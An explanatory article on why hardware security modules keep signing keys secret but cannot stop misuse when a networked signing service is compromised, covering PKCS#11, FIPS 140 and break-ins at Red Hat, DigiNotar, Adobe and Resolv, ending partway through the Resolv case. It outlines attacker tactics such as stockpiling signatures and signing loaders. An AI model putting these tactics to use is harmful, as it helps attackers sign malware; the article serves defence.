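# Whether hardware security modules protect signing keys when the signing service is networked

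## What does a hardware security module promise?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses cryptographic keys inside its own boundary. Software publishers, certification authorities and custodians of crypto-assets use HSMs to hold the private keys with which they sign programs, certificates and transactions. HSMs exist to prevent key extraction, in which someone obtains a copy of a key and can then sign in the owner's name from any computer, for as long as others trust the key. In key misuse, the key stays in the device but someone gets signatures that the owner never authorised. The risk of misuse grows when the HSM answers requests over a network, because an intruder can send requests from any computer that is permitted to do so.

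### Signatures, digests and certificates

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose a company wants to sign a two-gigabyte installer. It first runs the installer through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the digest. With the common function SHA-256 the digest is 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the installer gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The company then feeds the digest and its private key into a signature algorithm. Writing m for the file, H for the hash function and sk for the private (secret) key, the signature is

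σ = Sign(sk, H(m)).

The company publishes m together with σ. A customer's computer hashes the file it has downloaded and computes Verify(pk, H(m), σ), where pk is the company's public key. The answer is accept or reject. If someone has tampered with the file on the way, the digest comes out different and the check fails. The two keys belong together mathematically, but working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, approves three algorithms for this job: RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. (EdDSA in its basic form takes the whole message and does the hashing internally.)

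A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the customer also needs a reason to connect it with the company. A certification authority provides one by checking the company's identity and signing a certificate that ties the company's name to its public key. The customer's computer accepts the certificate because it already trusts the authority's key.

A successful signature check shows only that a particular key signed the file. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes signing as a process that binds a producer's identity to a specific piece of software. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues, 2024) points out that signed software can still have bugs. Concluding that the company meant to release the file also requires assuming that nobody else holds the key and that the company's own systems used it only on files the company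 wanted to sign.

### What stays inside the boundary

An HSM is meant to protect keys when an attacker has taken over the servers and workstations around it, according to Aumasson's *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*. The paper draws on seven years of running three HSM models at Taurus, a company that keeps crypto-assets for banks. An HSM is a small computer. Aumasson describes the inside as a chip with cryptographic accelerators, a minimal version of Linux, cryptographic libraries and a random number generator, all surrounded by anti-tampering controls.

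Programs usually access the module through PKCS#11, a standard interface that the standards body OASIS maintains. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) defines two ways the owner can mark a key. A "sensitive" key can never leave the device in readable form. An "unextractable" key cannot leave it even in encrypted form, though the device can still compute with it. Neither marking can be undone. Researchers have found ways around these rules in particular designs and products, but a module that follows them correctly keeps the key in.

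To get a signature, a program goes through a short sequence of calls, which appear here with their function names from the OASIS specification:

1. It opens a session with the "token", the interface's word for the device as programs address it (C_OpenSession).
2. It logs in as the normal user, typically with a PIN (C_Login).
3. It searches for the key it wants and receives a handle, a number that stands for the key in later calls (C_FindObjects).
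4. It names the key and the algorithm (C_SignInit), hands over the data or the digest, and gets the signature back (C_Sign).

The private key does not cross the interface at any step.

The second step is a form of activation, which makes a key in an HSM usable. Activation may also require a smartcard in a reader or a PIN typed on the device's own keypad. A person can do this for each release. An automated service that signs overnight cannot wait for a person, so either its server stores the PIN or an operator logs the service in once and leaves the session open.

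According to OASIS, once one session of an application logs in to a token, all of that application's sessions with the token count as logged in, including any it opens later. After that, PKCS#11 does not restrict which of the token's operations the user performs, and the call to C_Sign has no field for who wanted the signature or why.

OASIS acknowledges that a rogue program on the host computer can capture the PIN as it passes through the operating system, or alter commands on their way to the device to obtain services the real application never requested. It also says that none of these attacks can compromise a key marked "sensitive". That is a real assurance about the key, but the intruder can still have the device perform any operation the key allows.

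### One machine, a shared appliance or a cloud service

HSMs come in several forms, which differ mainly in who can reach them. The simplest plugs into one computer, and only programs on that computer can communicate with it directly. *Code Signing Secures the Software Your Business Runs on*, from the manufacturer Entrust, lists a card that serves the applications on a single server and a USB device for a desktop with fewer transactions.

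A network HSM is an appliance with its own network address, and several servers share it. Sharing saves money and lets a second appliance take over when one fails. Owners can divide such a device into partitions, or "slots", each with its own roles and credentials, so that one team's login does not give access to another team's keys. Administrators use a separate interface, which according to Aumasson runs over a serial port, a remote shell or a web connection, depending on the model. Owners therefore have to secure both the interface that servers use and the one for administrators. Aumasson advises them to keep the device off the internet and to accept connections only from listed machines.

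In the cloud, the provider owns the hardware. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a Windows machine signs programs with Microsoft's SignTool while the key sits in a rented module, AWS CloudHSM, on the same private network. A cloud key management service puts more of the provider's software between the customer's program and the key. The program calls a web interface, and the provider checks that the calling account has permission to use the key, then passes the operation to its HSMs. This is convenient, and the provider's permission system may well be better than one the customer would build. But Aumasson notes that the hardware may serve other tenants too, that the customer can change few settings, and that it is hard to be sure the service uses an HSM rather than software imitating one.

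Whether a key is exposed to a network depends on the path a signing request can take, not on the form of the hardware. A card inside a single server has no network address, but if that server runs a program that accepts signing requests from forty build machines, all forty can reach the key's signing function.

### What the FIPS 140 levels test

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian governments' standard for cryptographic modules. The current version, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), sets four levels of increasing strictness, so "FIPS 140 certified" means little without the level. *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the vendor SecureW2, summarizes the levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no physical protection, so a software library on an ordinary computer can pass. Level 2 adds evidence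 of tampering and role-based access. Level 3 adds resistance to tampering and requires the module to identify individual users, and Level 4 gives the highest assurance.

The requirements cover eleven areas, all concerning the module itself, including its interfaces, physical security, handling of secret values, self-tests, firmware security, and "roles, services, and authentication". Testing authentication can establish that the module refuses to sign without a valid login, but not that the customer gave the login to the right program, that the program is free of intruders, or that the module signed the file the release manager intended. NIST similarly warns in its signature standard that using a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the overall system.

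Many HSMs in service hold certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all of those certificates to move to a historical list in late September 2026. The validation programme still supports buying and using the modules for existing systems, so the move is little evidence that a given device has become weaker.

### From requester to module

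In most organisations, the person or machine that wants a signature sends a request to a separate program, the signing service, which communicates with the HSM. Encryption Consulting's *Code Signing Best Practices in the SDLC* recommends this separation on the grounds that the machines that build software are the most exposed part of the process and should hold no signing keys.

The requester, which may be a person, a build machine, a pipeline job or an AI agent, produces a file and computes its digest. It sends the digest, or sometimes the whole file, to the signing service along with proof of identity, such as a password, a client certificate or a short-lived token. The service checks that the requester may use the key and that any other conditions are met. If so, it passes the digest to the HSM over a session it has already logged in to. The HSM computes the signature and returns it to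 the service, which sends it to the requester.

Every judgement about a request happens in the signing service. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by staff of NIST and the US National Security Agency, assigns the decision to the "signer", the party that manages the keys. The signer verifies the identity and authority of the developers who submit code, may examine the code, and may require approval from two or more trusted people. The HSM takes no part in these checks. It authenticates the signing service's login, but it cannot distinguish an honest request from a fraudulent one, because both arrive as the same sequence of calls and differ only in 32 bytes of the last call.

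### Three properties, one of them from the hardware

People who say that an HSM "protects the signing key" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A hardware security module is designed to keep the signing key secret through its casing, its restricted set of commands and markings that forbid the key's export. A flaw in the module can expose the key, but the owner does not have to trust the surrounding servers to keep it secret.

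An HSM requires a login so that only permitted parties can use the key, but it cannot distinguish a rightful holder of the credential from a thief. Aumasson lists compromised caller credentials first among the things that can go wrong, because they let a thief use the HSM freely, with no filtering. Protection depends on how well the signing service and its host guard the credential, and on how well the service identifies its own requesters.

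An ordinary HSM does not ensure that only intended content is signed. It receives a digest, which cannot be turned back into the file, so it cannot distinguish a tested release from malware. Sending it the whole file would not help much, since the device has no record of what the company decided to release. Some modules let customers load their own code, which can check a request before the key is used. The protection then comes from the customer's rules, and the hardware prevents intruders outside the module from changing them.

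Cooper and colleagues also list theft of a private signing key and the signing of unauthorised or malicious code as separate threats. They trace the second to honest mistakes, poor governance, insiders and break-ins to development or signing systems. They recommend storing keys in an HSM to keep them secret. Their recommendations against unauthorised signing are to identify and authorise submitters, require approval by two people, review the code and inspect the logs regularly.

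Cryptographers prove that good signature schemes are "unforgeable", but these proofs do not close the gap, because a signature the signer makes at the attacker's request does not count as a forgery. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the standard definition, unforgeability under chosen-message attack, in 1988. It describes a game in which the attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. These messages form the set Q. The attacker wins by producing a message m* and a signature σ* such that Verify accepts the pair and m* is not in Q. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

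Under this definition, the attacker can use a signing oracle, a system that signs whatever anyone submits without revealing the key, and wins only by producing a valid signature on a message the oracle has not signed. If an intruder submits malware to a company's signing service and gets a valid signature, that is not a forgery, because the malware is now in Q, the set of messages the oracle has signed. The definition does not consider whether the request was authorised.

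The guarantee is still useful because, if the key stays in the module and the signature scheme is unforgeable, an intruder who has fraudulently obtained a thousand signatures still cannot make another without the module. Cutting off the intruder's access therefore stops new signatures, whereas an intruder who had extracted the key could keep signing. The existing signatures continue to verify until someone finds them and gets other people's computers to reject them.

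## What can an attacker do from a computer that is allowed to request signatures?

An intruder who has neither the key nor physical access to the HSM can still get valid signatures by sending requests that look like everyone else's. How many signatures, on which files and with which keys, depends on where the intruder has broken into the chain between requester and module. There are four positions to consider:

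- The requester. The intruder controls a build machine, a developer's laptop or a pipeline job that may ask for signatures.
- The signing service. The intruder controls the program that accepts or refuses requests, for instance through a flaw in its web interface.
- The host that holds the HSM login. The intruder controls the operating system of the computer that connects to the module, and can read the PIN stored there.
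- The HSM administrator's account. The intruder has the credentials for configuring the module and managing its users.

The signing service and the HSM login often share a server. They are still worth separating because a flaw in the service's program does not always give an intruder control of the whole operating system, and an organisation can put the login on a separate gateway machine.

### One false request from four starting points

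Suppose a company signs its installer with a key in a network HSM, and a build machine is allowed to request signatures with that key. An attacker wants a signature on an installer that contains a back door.

An attacker on build-17 can hash the doctored installer and send the digest with the machine's own credential. The attacker can also tamper with the build so that build-17 produces the doctored installer and submits it as usual. The signing service checks the credential, confirms that build-17 may use the installer key, and passes the digest to the module. The attacker can get signatures only from keys that build-17 may use, which include the installer key but not, say, the key for device drivers. The service also logs the request under build-17's name on a machine the attacker does not control.

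If the service accepts bare digests, whoever controls build-17 can use it as a signing oracle, because the service can't inspect a file's contents from its digest. If it requires the whole file, it can at least scan the file and compute the digest itself. Requiring a second person to approve each request helps only if that person can examine the file independently. An approver who sees only a file name and a digest that build-17 supplied is blind signing, which means approving or producing a signature without independently seeing what is being signed.

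An attacker who controls the signing service can skip its checks and sign the doctored installer without a build machine, credential or approval. The attacker can use every key available to the service, including the one for drivers, and can falsely attribute the signature to build-17 in the log or leave it unlogged. The attacker doesn't need to steal the PIN, because the attacker's code running inside the service can use the login that is already open.

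A separate program on the same host cannot use the signing service's existing login. In an example from OASIS, one application tries to close another's session and receives an error that no such session exists. An attacker who controls the host therefore has to log in separately, with a PIN read from the service's configuration or captured as the service uses it. The attacker's program then talks to the module directly, so the signing service's log does not record its requests. The login also lets the attacker create and destroy keys, and the PIN works from any other machine whose connections the module accepts.

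An attacker who steals only the administrator's account cannot directly sign the doctored installer. PKCS#11 defines two types of user. The Security Officer, who is the administrator, initialises the token and sets the normal user's PIN, but only the normal user may access private keys. Thales' *Best Practices*, from the manual for its Luna range of HSMs, describes the same split, in which the HSM's Security Officer has the most administrative power but cannot access the contents of the partitions where applications keep their keys.

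An attacker who steals the Security Officer's credentials can get in indirectly, by setting a new PIN for the normal user and logging in with it. If the device has only one normal user, this locks out the signing service, and somebody will investigate when releases stop. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes a less noticeable route, which is that administrators of some HSMs can add users as operators of the partitions inside. Thales also notes that customers who do not need to separate the roles can let one person control the credentials for all of them. An attacker who breaks into that person's laptop then gets every role's credentials. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) insists that production applications never use the Security Officer's credentials, because those applications are the most likely place for a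 break-in.

### Why the module cannot object

Every successful attack ends in the same call, and the module receives only a digest. The SHA-256 digest of an empty file begins e3b0c442 and that of a file containing only "abc" begins ba7816bf, but neither digest reveals anything about its file. The module could compare each incoming digest with a list of approved ones, but a person or program outside the module would have to supply that list, and an attacker would then target the supplier.

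Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that moving the key from a PC into an HSM puts it in a box that does anything an attacker in control of the PC wants (*HSM's to be required for Code Signing Certificates*, 2017).

The module is also poorly suited to detecting requests that are unusually frequent or come at odd hours. Many owners run several identical modules behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. Aumasson calls this "stateless" arrangement convenient and simple to manage, because the configuration stays fixed after an initial ceremony. But a module that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect that it has signed ten thousand times in one night. Counters and time-based rules need stored state, which the owner must keep consistent across at least two devices.

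### A key that is always ready

Physical activation hinders a remote intruder, who cannot insert a smartcard, but it is impractical for an automated pipeline, which cannot wait for a person. A company that releases several times a day would need an operator constantly at the device.

Manufacturers therefore let the activation persist. On Luna modules that use a physical key for login, an operator plugs the key into a separate keypad and the HSM caches the secret stored on it. According to Thales' *Activation and Auto-activation on PED-Authenticated Partitions*, the operator can then store the key safely while applications continue to open sessions and perform operations. Any registered client with the partition's password can do so, according to an older page of the Thales manual. An unattended service has to store that password where it can read it, so an intruder who controls the service's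 host can read it too.

The owner can also turn on "auto-activation". According to Thales' *Activation on Multifactor Quorum-Authenticated Partitions*, the cached credentials then survive a reboot or a power cut of up to two hours, and clients can reconnect without anyone presenting the physical key. This spares an operator a trip to the data centre after every brief power failure, but it also means that restarting the appliance during an incident does not lock the signing key. Keeping the physical key in a safe stops a stranger from activating the partition, but does not stop an intruder from using it while it is active.

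Activating the key by hand for every release gives an intruder less time to misuse it but doesn't prevent misuse. Malware on the workstation can wait for the operator to insert the card, then replace the genuine installer's digest with that of a doctored one. The operator sees the usual prompt and, despite following the procedure correctly, is again signing blind. If each activation permits only one signature, the intruder can get only one doctored installer signed per release, and the genuine installer is left unsigned, which someone may notice.

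### Stockpiling signatures

With an active key, the intruder can collect signatures now and use them later. Suppose malware on build-17 sends one extra request a minute, slowly enough to blend in with a busy company's builds. After 12 days it has

60 × 24 × 12 = 17,280 signatures.

An intruder who expects to be caught soon can request signatures quickly instead. At 1,000 requests a second, if the service and the module can keep up, one hour yields 3.6 million signatures. An ECDSA signature on the widely used P-256 curve is 64 bytes long, so they would take up only about 230 megabytes.

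Even if the owner disconnects build-17, changes every PIN and unplugs the HSM, the 17,280 signatures will still verify until other people's computers are updated to reject them.

An intruder who stockpiles signatures must choose the files in advance. A signature made over one digest is valid only for a file with that digest, so the stockpile will not cover malware written next year. The intruder can partly get around this limit by getting a signature on a small loader, a program that downloads and runs whatever its author supplies later. This helps on any system that checks the loader's signature but not that of the code it fetches. The intruder can also get signatures on thousands of slightly different copies of one program, so that a defender who blocks one digest leaves the others working.

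Keys that sign certificates are a worse case, because one signature may be enough. Suppose an intruder gets a certification authority's key to sign a certificate that authorizes the intruder's own key to issue others. The intruder can then issue certificates from an ordinary laptop until verifiers reject that one certificate, even though the authority's key never left its module. An ordinary code-signing certificate cannot be used to issue others, so this mainly concerns certification authorities such as DigiNotar, whose break-in the next section describes.

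### Is misuse as bad as theft?

Gutmann calls the security gained from an HSM marginal, though he grants that an HSM is perfect for compliance because the owner can show an auditor a physical object that contains the key. He cites the false signatures that intruders obtained from Adobe's HSM, which in his view at most slowed them down. Focardi and Luccio share his premise that an attacker with access to the module's interface can produce any signature. They accept that the difference between using a key and copying it might seem insignificant, but they call it very important and say that preventing copying is the only extra protection the hardware provides.

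They are weighing different parts of the damage, and it helps to put the timing in symbols. Let t₀ be the moment the intruder gains access, t₁ the moment the owner shuts the intruder out, and T the moment the last verifier stops accepting the key. If the intruder signs at a steady rate r, then

new false signatures with misuse = r(t₁ − t₀),

new false signatures with extraction = r(T − t₀).

The HSM saves the owner the difference, r(T − t₁). In the slow example, t₁ comes 12 days after t₀. If customers' computers take another year to reject the key, an intruder who had copied it could sign for 377 days instead of 12, and could sign files written in response to later events. Signatures made before t₁ do the same harm whether or not the intruder copied the key.

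This saving depends on the owner shutting the intruder out at t₁. If the intruder got no further than build-17, cleaning that machine is enough. If the intruder broke into the host, the owner must also change the PIN, end the open sessions and cancel the cached activation. If the intruder stole an administrator's account, the owner must look for operators nobody remembers adding.

An intruder cannot get signatures faster than the module and the signing service produce them, a limit that would not apply if the intruder had extracted the key. But planting a back door in one popular program takes only one signature, and for that purpose Gutmann's "speed bump" is a fair description. The limit matters more when every victim or transaction needs a separate signature.

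Misuse should also be easier to trace, because every false signature requires a request that somebody could record. Focardi and Luccio argue that continued misuse of the module itself would be discovered in the medium or long term, whereas someone with a copy of the key can use it undetected. *A Holistic Approach to Enhanced Security and Privacy in Digital Health Passports* (2021), which proposes splitting a signing key among several servers, makes a similar comparison for a dishonest administrator. According to the paper, loading malicious software to misuse an HSM temporarily might not be hard, but companies generally have procedures that catch it quickly. If the servers store their shares of the key unencrypted, the same administrator could steal them without leaving a log entry. Both papers present these claims as expectations and don't measure how long real misuse went unnoticed.

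Whether misuse of a key leaves a trace depends on who keeps the record. SignPath's *Code Signing*, a vendor's comparison of ways to store keys, notes that theft of a USB token is easy to detect because the token is missing, but that nobody can detect abuse of its key unless the device keeps its own log. Logging inside an HSM can cause problems. Aumasson reports that an HSM running custom code froze when it wrote one log entry per message, and stayed frozen until someone cycled the power.

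Older devices differed in how well they recorded their operations. In the mailing-list discussion, Rich Salz of Akamai recalled HSMs from the SET card-payment system whose custom code put an operation count and a digest of the inputs into every reply, so an owner holding replies 400 and 402 would know that one was missing. Gutmann answered that Fortezza cryptographic cards had both a counter and a clock, but the untrusted host read out their values and added them to the data it asked the card to sign, so it could substitute false ones. He calls such devices "crypto yes-boxes".

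The signing record helps with recovery. Focardi and Luccio give the example of a certification authority that keeps its root key in an HSM. If an intruder has temporarily used the key inside the HSM, the authority can revoke the rogue certificates and keep the rest. If the key itself has leaked, the authority must revoke the root, which invalidates every certificate signed with it, including legitimate ones.

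The milder remedy, withdrawing the false signatures one by one, requires a complete list of them. An owner who doesn't know whether the intruder obtained 40 or 40,000 may have to abandon the key, just as if someone had stolen it. Cooper and colleagues recommend protecting the logs so that a breach of the signing system does not let anyone overwrite past entries. That preserves the record from before the breach, but an intruder who controls the service may still keep new requests out of the logs.

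The claim that misuse is as bad as theft is therefore wrong about duration for all four positions, provided the owner can evict the intruder and the intruder has not obtained a certificate with signing powers of its own. The difficulty of recovery depends on the position. An intruder confined to build-17 leaves a list of requests in a log on another machine, which the owner can work through. An intruder on the host may leave no list, and the clean-up is then much like the one after a theft.

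### What disappears when an analysis merges the two

Some security tools make no distinction between misuse and theft. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, extend MulVAL, an open-source program that works out how an attacker could move through a network. An analyst enters facts about the network, such as which program runs on which host, and MulVAL applies if-then rules to derive what an attacker could reach. One of the new rules concerns signing keys:

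compromisedK(PrivateKey) :- compromisedH(H), wasPresent(PrivateKey, H)

The symbol ":-" means "if". Under the rule, a private key is compromised if it was present on a compromised host H. Under further rules, everything signed with a compromised key counts as malicious, and any host that ran a malicious program counts as compromised.

This rule is reasonable for a key in an ordinary file, which an intruder on the host can copy. With an HSM, the analyst has to decide whether the key was "present" on the signing server, and either answer gives a poor result. Suppose an intruder controlled the server for two days, and the key has signed 400 releases over three years. If the analyst enters the key as present, the graph marks all 400 releases as malicious, including those from years before the intrusion, and marks every customer machine that ran one as compromised. If the analyst enters it as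 absent because it sits in the HSM, the rule never applies, and the graph has no path from the compromised server through the key to a false signature, although the intruder could have obtained thousands.

An analyst could restore the missing path by entering the signing service as a build step that turns unsigned files into signed ones, since the extension treats the output of a compromised build step as malicious. But the printed rules don't account for times or numbers of signatures, so three years of output would still be treated as malicious because of the two-day intrusion.

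The tool is mainly meant to find possible attack paths that deserve investigation, so being too suspicious does limited harm. Soeiro and colleagues accept that the paths may be false alarms, but argue that checking them still takes less work than checking everything. The rules are less suited to deciding whether to buy an HSM, because moving the key into one would appear either to change nothing or to remove the danger completely. An owner also cannot use them to work out which signatures to withdraw after a break-in. For that, the model would need a separate fact for "this host could use this key", with a start and an end time, and a rule that marks only signatures made between those times as suspect.

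## What happened in break-ins where the key stayed in the hardware?

Intruders at Red Hat, DigiNotar, Adobe and Resolv obtained valid signatures from the companies' keys. Adobe stated that its key never left the HSM. The same is probably true of the keys at DigiNotar and Resolv, but the evidence is indirect. It is uncertain whether Red Hat's key was in hardware.

### Red Hat, 2008

In August 2008, somebody used a genuine Red Hat key to sign altered Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and 5 packages of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote Linux machines. Red Hat's page on the incident, *CVE-2008-3844*, describes the alteration as a Trojan horse of unknown impact. A computer that checked only the signature would have accepted the packages.

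The page has no information on how the intruder got the packages signed, how Red Hat noticed, or where the company kept the key. The claim that the key was in a hardware token comes from a reader's comment. This is too little evidence to conclude anything about what a token prevents.

The case does show why it helps to control distribution separately from signing, since an attacker with a valid signature still has to get the file onto someone's computer. Red Hat's official sources never carried the false packages, so the only customers at risk were those who got their packages elsewhere. According to Red Hat's page, there were no known unofficial copies in circulation as of 27 August.

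### DigiNotar, 2011: from a web server to the certificate servers

Browsers worldwide trusted DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority whose certificates secured websites and government services. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in from about 400 disk images of 265 computers. They worked for Fox-IT, a security company that investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government.

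DigiNotar kept its certificate servers and its network HSM in a room that staff entered through interlocking doors, using an electronic card, a hand scanner and a PIN. Two people had to approve each request for a certificate. An employee at a separate workstation then sent the approved request to a certificate server, where software had the HSM sign it automatically. The HSM could sign only if someone had already activated the right key by inserting a smartcard and entering a PIN. Because the two-person check took place before a request reached the certificate server, an intruder on that server could skip it.

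The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers that ran an outdated website program with known flaws, and then reached a database server in the office network, probably with a password stored in a web server's configuration file. By 1 July the intruder was in the secure segment that held the certificate servers. No one could connect to that segment directly from the internet, so the intruder disguised remote-desktop sessions as ordinary encrypted web traffic and relayed them through other compromised machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not determine exactly how the intruder crossed into the secure segment, but they note that the firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions for traffic between segments.

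The intruder took over all eight certificate servers but needed longer to get a certificate signed. Signing attempts began on 2 July, and for eight days the intruder experimented with the certificate software's web interface and wrote scripts for it. One script contained two lists of 113 signing requests. At 13:05 on 10 July, the intruder obtained a certificate that covered every subdomain of google.com.

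By midnight the intruder had 85 certificates from that server and 198 from a second one. Bursts of 124 more followed on 18 and 20 July, which gives

85 + 198 + 124 + 124 = 531.

DigiNotar said the last burst duplicated the one before and that it had already taken steps to keep those certificates from getting out. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat 531 rogue certificates as a minimum, because they could identify one only by its conspicuous name. Of these, 344 had website names, including those of Skype, the CIA and the anonymity network Tor. The other 187 had "Root CA" in their names, imitating authorities such as VeriSign and Thawte. None of the 333 certificates that the investigators recovered had the power to issue further certificates. They found no sign that the intruder had obtained one that had this power, but they could not rule it out.

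DigiNotar discovered the misuse on 19 July, nine days after its servers issued the first rogue certificate. Staff had repaired a broken daily automated test, which then showed that the servers had issued certificates that the back office had no record of. The company revoked those it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident.

DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent Google certificate. Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, but the certificate software logged names and not serial numbers. This certificate's number was only in a deleted database file, which investigators later recovered. From 4 August, 11 days after the last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network, an attacker intercepted Google traffic in Iran using the certificate, which the intruder had got signed during the break-in. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning that his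 Chrome browser had displayed, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By then computers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, had checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was valid.

### Which of DigiNotar's keys could the intruder use?

An intruder who controlled a certificate server could issue certificates only if the matching key was also active in the HSM. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore tried to work out which keys had been active during the intrusion.

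The HSM's own log did not help the investigation, because the device kept entries only briefly and lost them when it was turned off. Someone had already turned it off before the investigation began. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

DigiNotar also had no record of when staff had inserted or removed the smartcards, except for the card for the CCV authority, which issued certificates for electronic payments in shops. DigiNotar reported that this card had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

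The investigators used revocation lists to work out which keys an intruder could have used. A certification authority regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and DigiNotar's software did this automatically. The HSM could sign a new list only if the authority's key was active. A log entry for an automatic list was therefore evidence that the key was active at that moment and that an intruder on the server could have used it. The logs showed such lists for 62 authorities on six of the eight servers, though 27 of the 62 were on a test server.

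Automatic lists in the logs indicate that an authority's key was active, but their absence does not show that it was inactive, because an employee might still have activated the key for ordinary work while the intruder controlled the server. The investigators also could not rely on the logs to show that nothing had happened, because the logs were stored on the same compromised servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights. On the server that issued certificates for legally binding signatures and for government use, the log stopped at 02:13 on 2 July and resumed eight hours later. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treated suspicious entries as inconclusive evidence of misuse and did not treat their absence as evidence either way.

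The intruder may also have tried to use the HSM without going through the certificate software, whose log would not have recorded any such requests. On one server, the program files that communicated with the HSM had unusual timestamps from the night of 2 July. Their contents matched the manufacturer's originals, but the intruder could have altered the files and later restored them.

The HSM's log was gone and the servers' logs were unreliable, so nobody could compile a full list of false certificates. The investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. They also thought the software might produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a legitimate one but a different public key, so even certificates dated before the break-in were in doubt. That ruled out Focardi and Luccio's milder remedy of revoking only the rogue certificates. Hoogstraaten and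 colleagues concluded that every authority on the compromised servers except CCV had to lose its trusted status. A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe the HSM as a device that does not let keys out unencrypted, but they report no test of whether any key got out. The intruder came back for more certificates on 18 July, which is weak evidence that the keys stayed inside, because someone with a copy of the key would not have needed to return. Whether the keys stayed inside made little difference to DigiNotar, since browser makers had to stop trusting its authorities either way.

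Keeping the key in hardware clearly helped only in the case of the CCV authority. The intruder also controlled that authority's server and had installed a password-cracking tool there, but could not use the key because its smartcard was in a vault. This conclusion rests mainly on DigiNotar's statement about the card. The server's log shows no activity between 17 June and 22 July, but the intruder could have altered it.

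### Adobe, 2012: a build server asks politely

At Adobe the intruders had the weakest of the four positions, that of an ordinary requester. According to Adobe's blog post, quoted in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012), they first broke into another of the company's machines and moved from there to a build server. The server's configuration did not meet Adobe's standards, and the process for granting machines access to the signing service had failed to catch this.

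The build server could request signatures from the signing service but had no other power over Adobe's keys or certificates. That access was enough for the intruders, who submitted their files through the "standard protocol used for valid Adobe software".

Adobe let the build server's account read the source code of only one product, and Adobe's review found that the account had not changed that code. But whatever checks the signing service made, they did not stop the server from getting signatures on files unrelated to that product.

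Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) identifies three signed files, which made up two malicious utilities. The first file, myGeeksmail.dll, is an add-on for Microsoft's web server software. Its signature dates from the evening of 25 July 2012, California time. The other two are pwdump7, a program that extracts password hashes from Windows, and a code library it uses. Their signatures date from the following evening, 27 seconds apart.

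Pwdump7 was already publicly available, so the intruders must have wanted the signature rather than the program. A reader of Esler's article suggested they wanted to run it on a server that blocks unknown programs but accepts anything Adobe has signed. Adobe's Brad Arkin said attackers typically use such files in targeted attacks, to gain higher privileges and spread within a network they have already entered (iTnews, *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*).

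Adobe learned of the misuse when it received the two utilities from a single source, according to a copy of its post on The Mail Archive. It shut down its signing system as soon as it had verified the signatures, and SiliconANGLE (2012) reports that an interim service took over. Adobe announced the misuse publicly on 27 September, 64 days after the first known false signature. By then its investigators had forensic evidence linking the build server to the signing of the utilities.

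The Next Web (2012) reported that, according to the security company F-Secure, the certificate had signed over 5,000 pieces of malware. This conflicts with Adobe's account of three files, and the article gives no breakdown. One guess is that the larger figure counts every file signed with the certificate, including legitimate products, which could easily reach thousands because Adobe had held the certificate since December 2010. Adobe's figure is better supported.

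Adobe had kept the key in an HSM at a physically secure site, and said it could confirm that nobody had extracted it. That statement came from the company's own investigation, which was still under way. Esler knew and trusted Arkin, but warned that the extent of the damage was unknown.

On 4 October Adobe revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July, a date about two weeks before the first known false signature. Earlier signatures remained valid, and Adobe reissued later releases under a new certificate. The revocation affected its Windows software and three applications that also ran on Macintosh computers.

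The HSM protected Adobe in the week between the announcement and the revocation. The certificate was still valid, but the intruders could not sign anything new because the signing system was shut down and the key was still inside the module. If they had held a copy of the key, they would have had seven days' notice to sign whatever they might need later.

### Resolv, 2026: permission to use a cloud key

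Resolv issues USR, a stablecoin (a crypto-token meant to hold a fixed value) pegged to one dollar. To get new USR, a customer deposits other tokens with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A Resolv server outside the blockchain then decides how many USR the customer should receive and signs an instruction to create, or "mint", that many. According to *Explained* (2026), an analysis by the security company Halborn, the contract did not check the amount against the deposit. Anyone who could sign with the server's key could therefore mint as much USR as they liked. The key was in AWS's cloud-based Key Management Service.

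Attackers attacked Resolv on 22 March 2026. Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) quotes the company's post-mortem, which traces the attack to a contractor who had once contributed to another project. When attackers compromised that project, they obtained a credential for the contractor's account on GitHub, a site where companies store and build their code. The account gave them access to Resolv's code repositories, where they added an automated job that collected credentials for Resolv's cloud systems. They then removed their own access to cover their tracks.

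The attackers spent several days exploring the cloud account. Resolv's access controls blocked several of their attempts to get signing rights over the minting key. Eventually they found a role that could manage access policies, and used it to change the key's policy so that they could sign. This put them in the position of the administrator described in the previous section.

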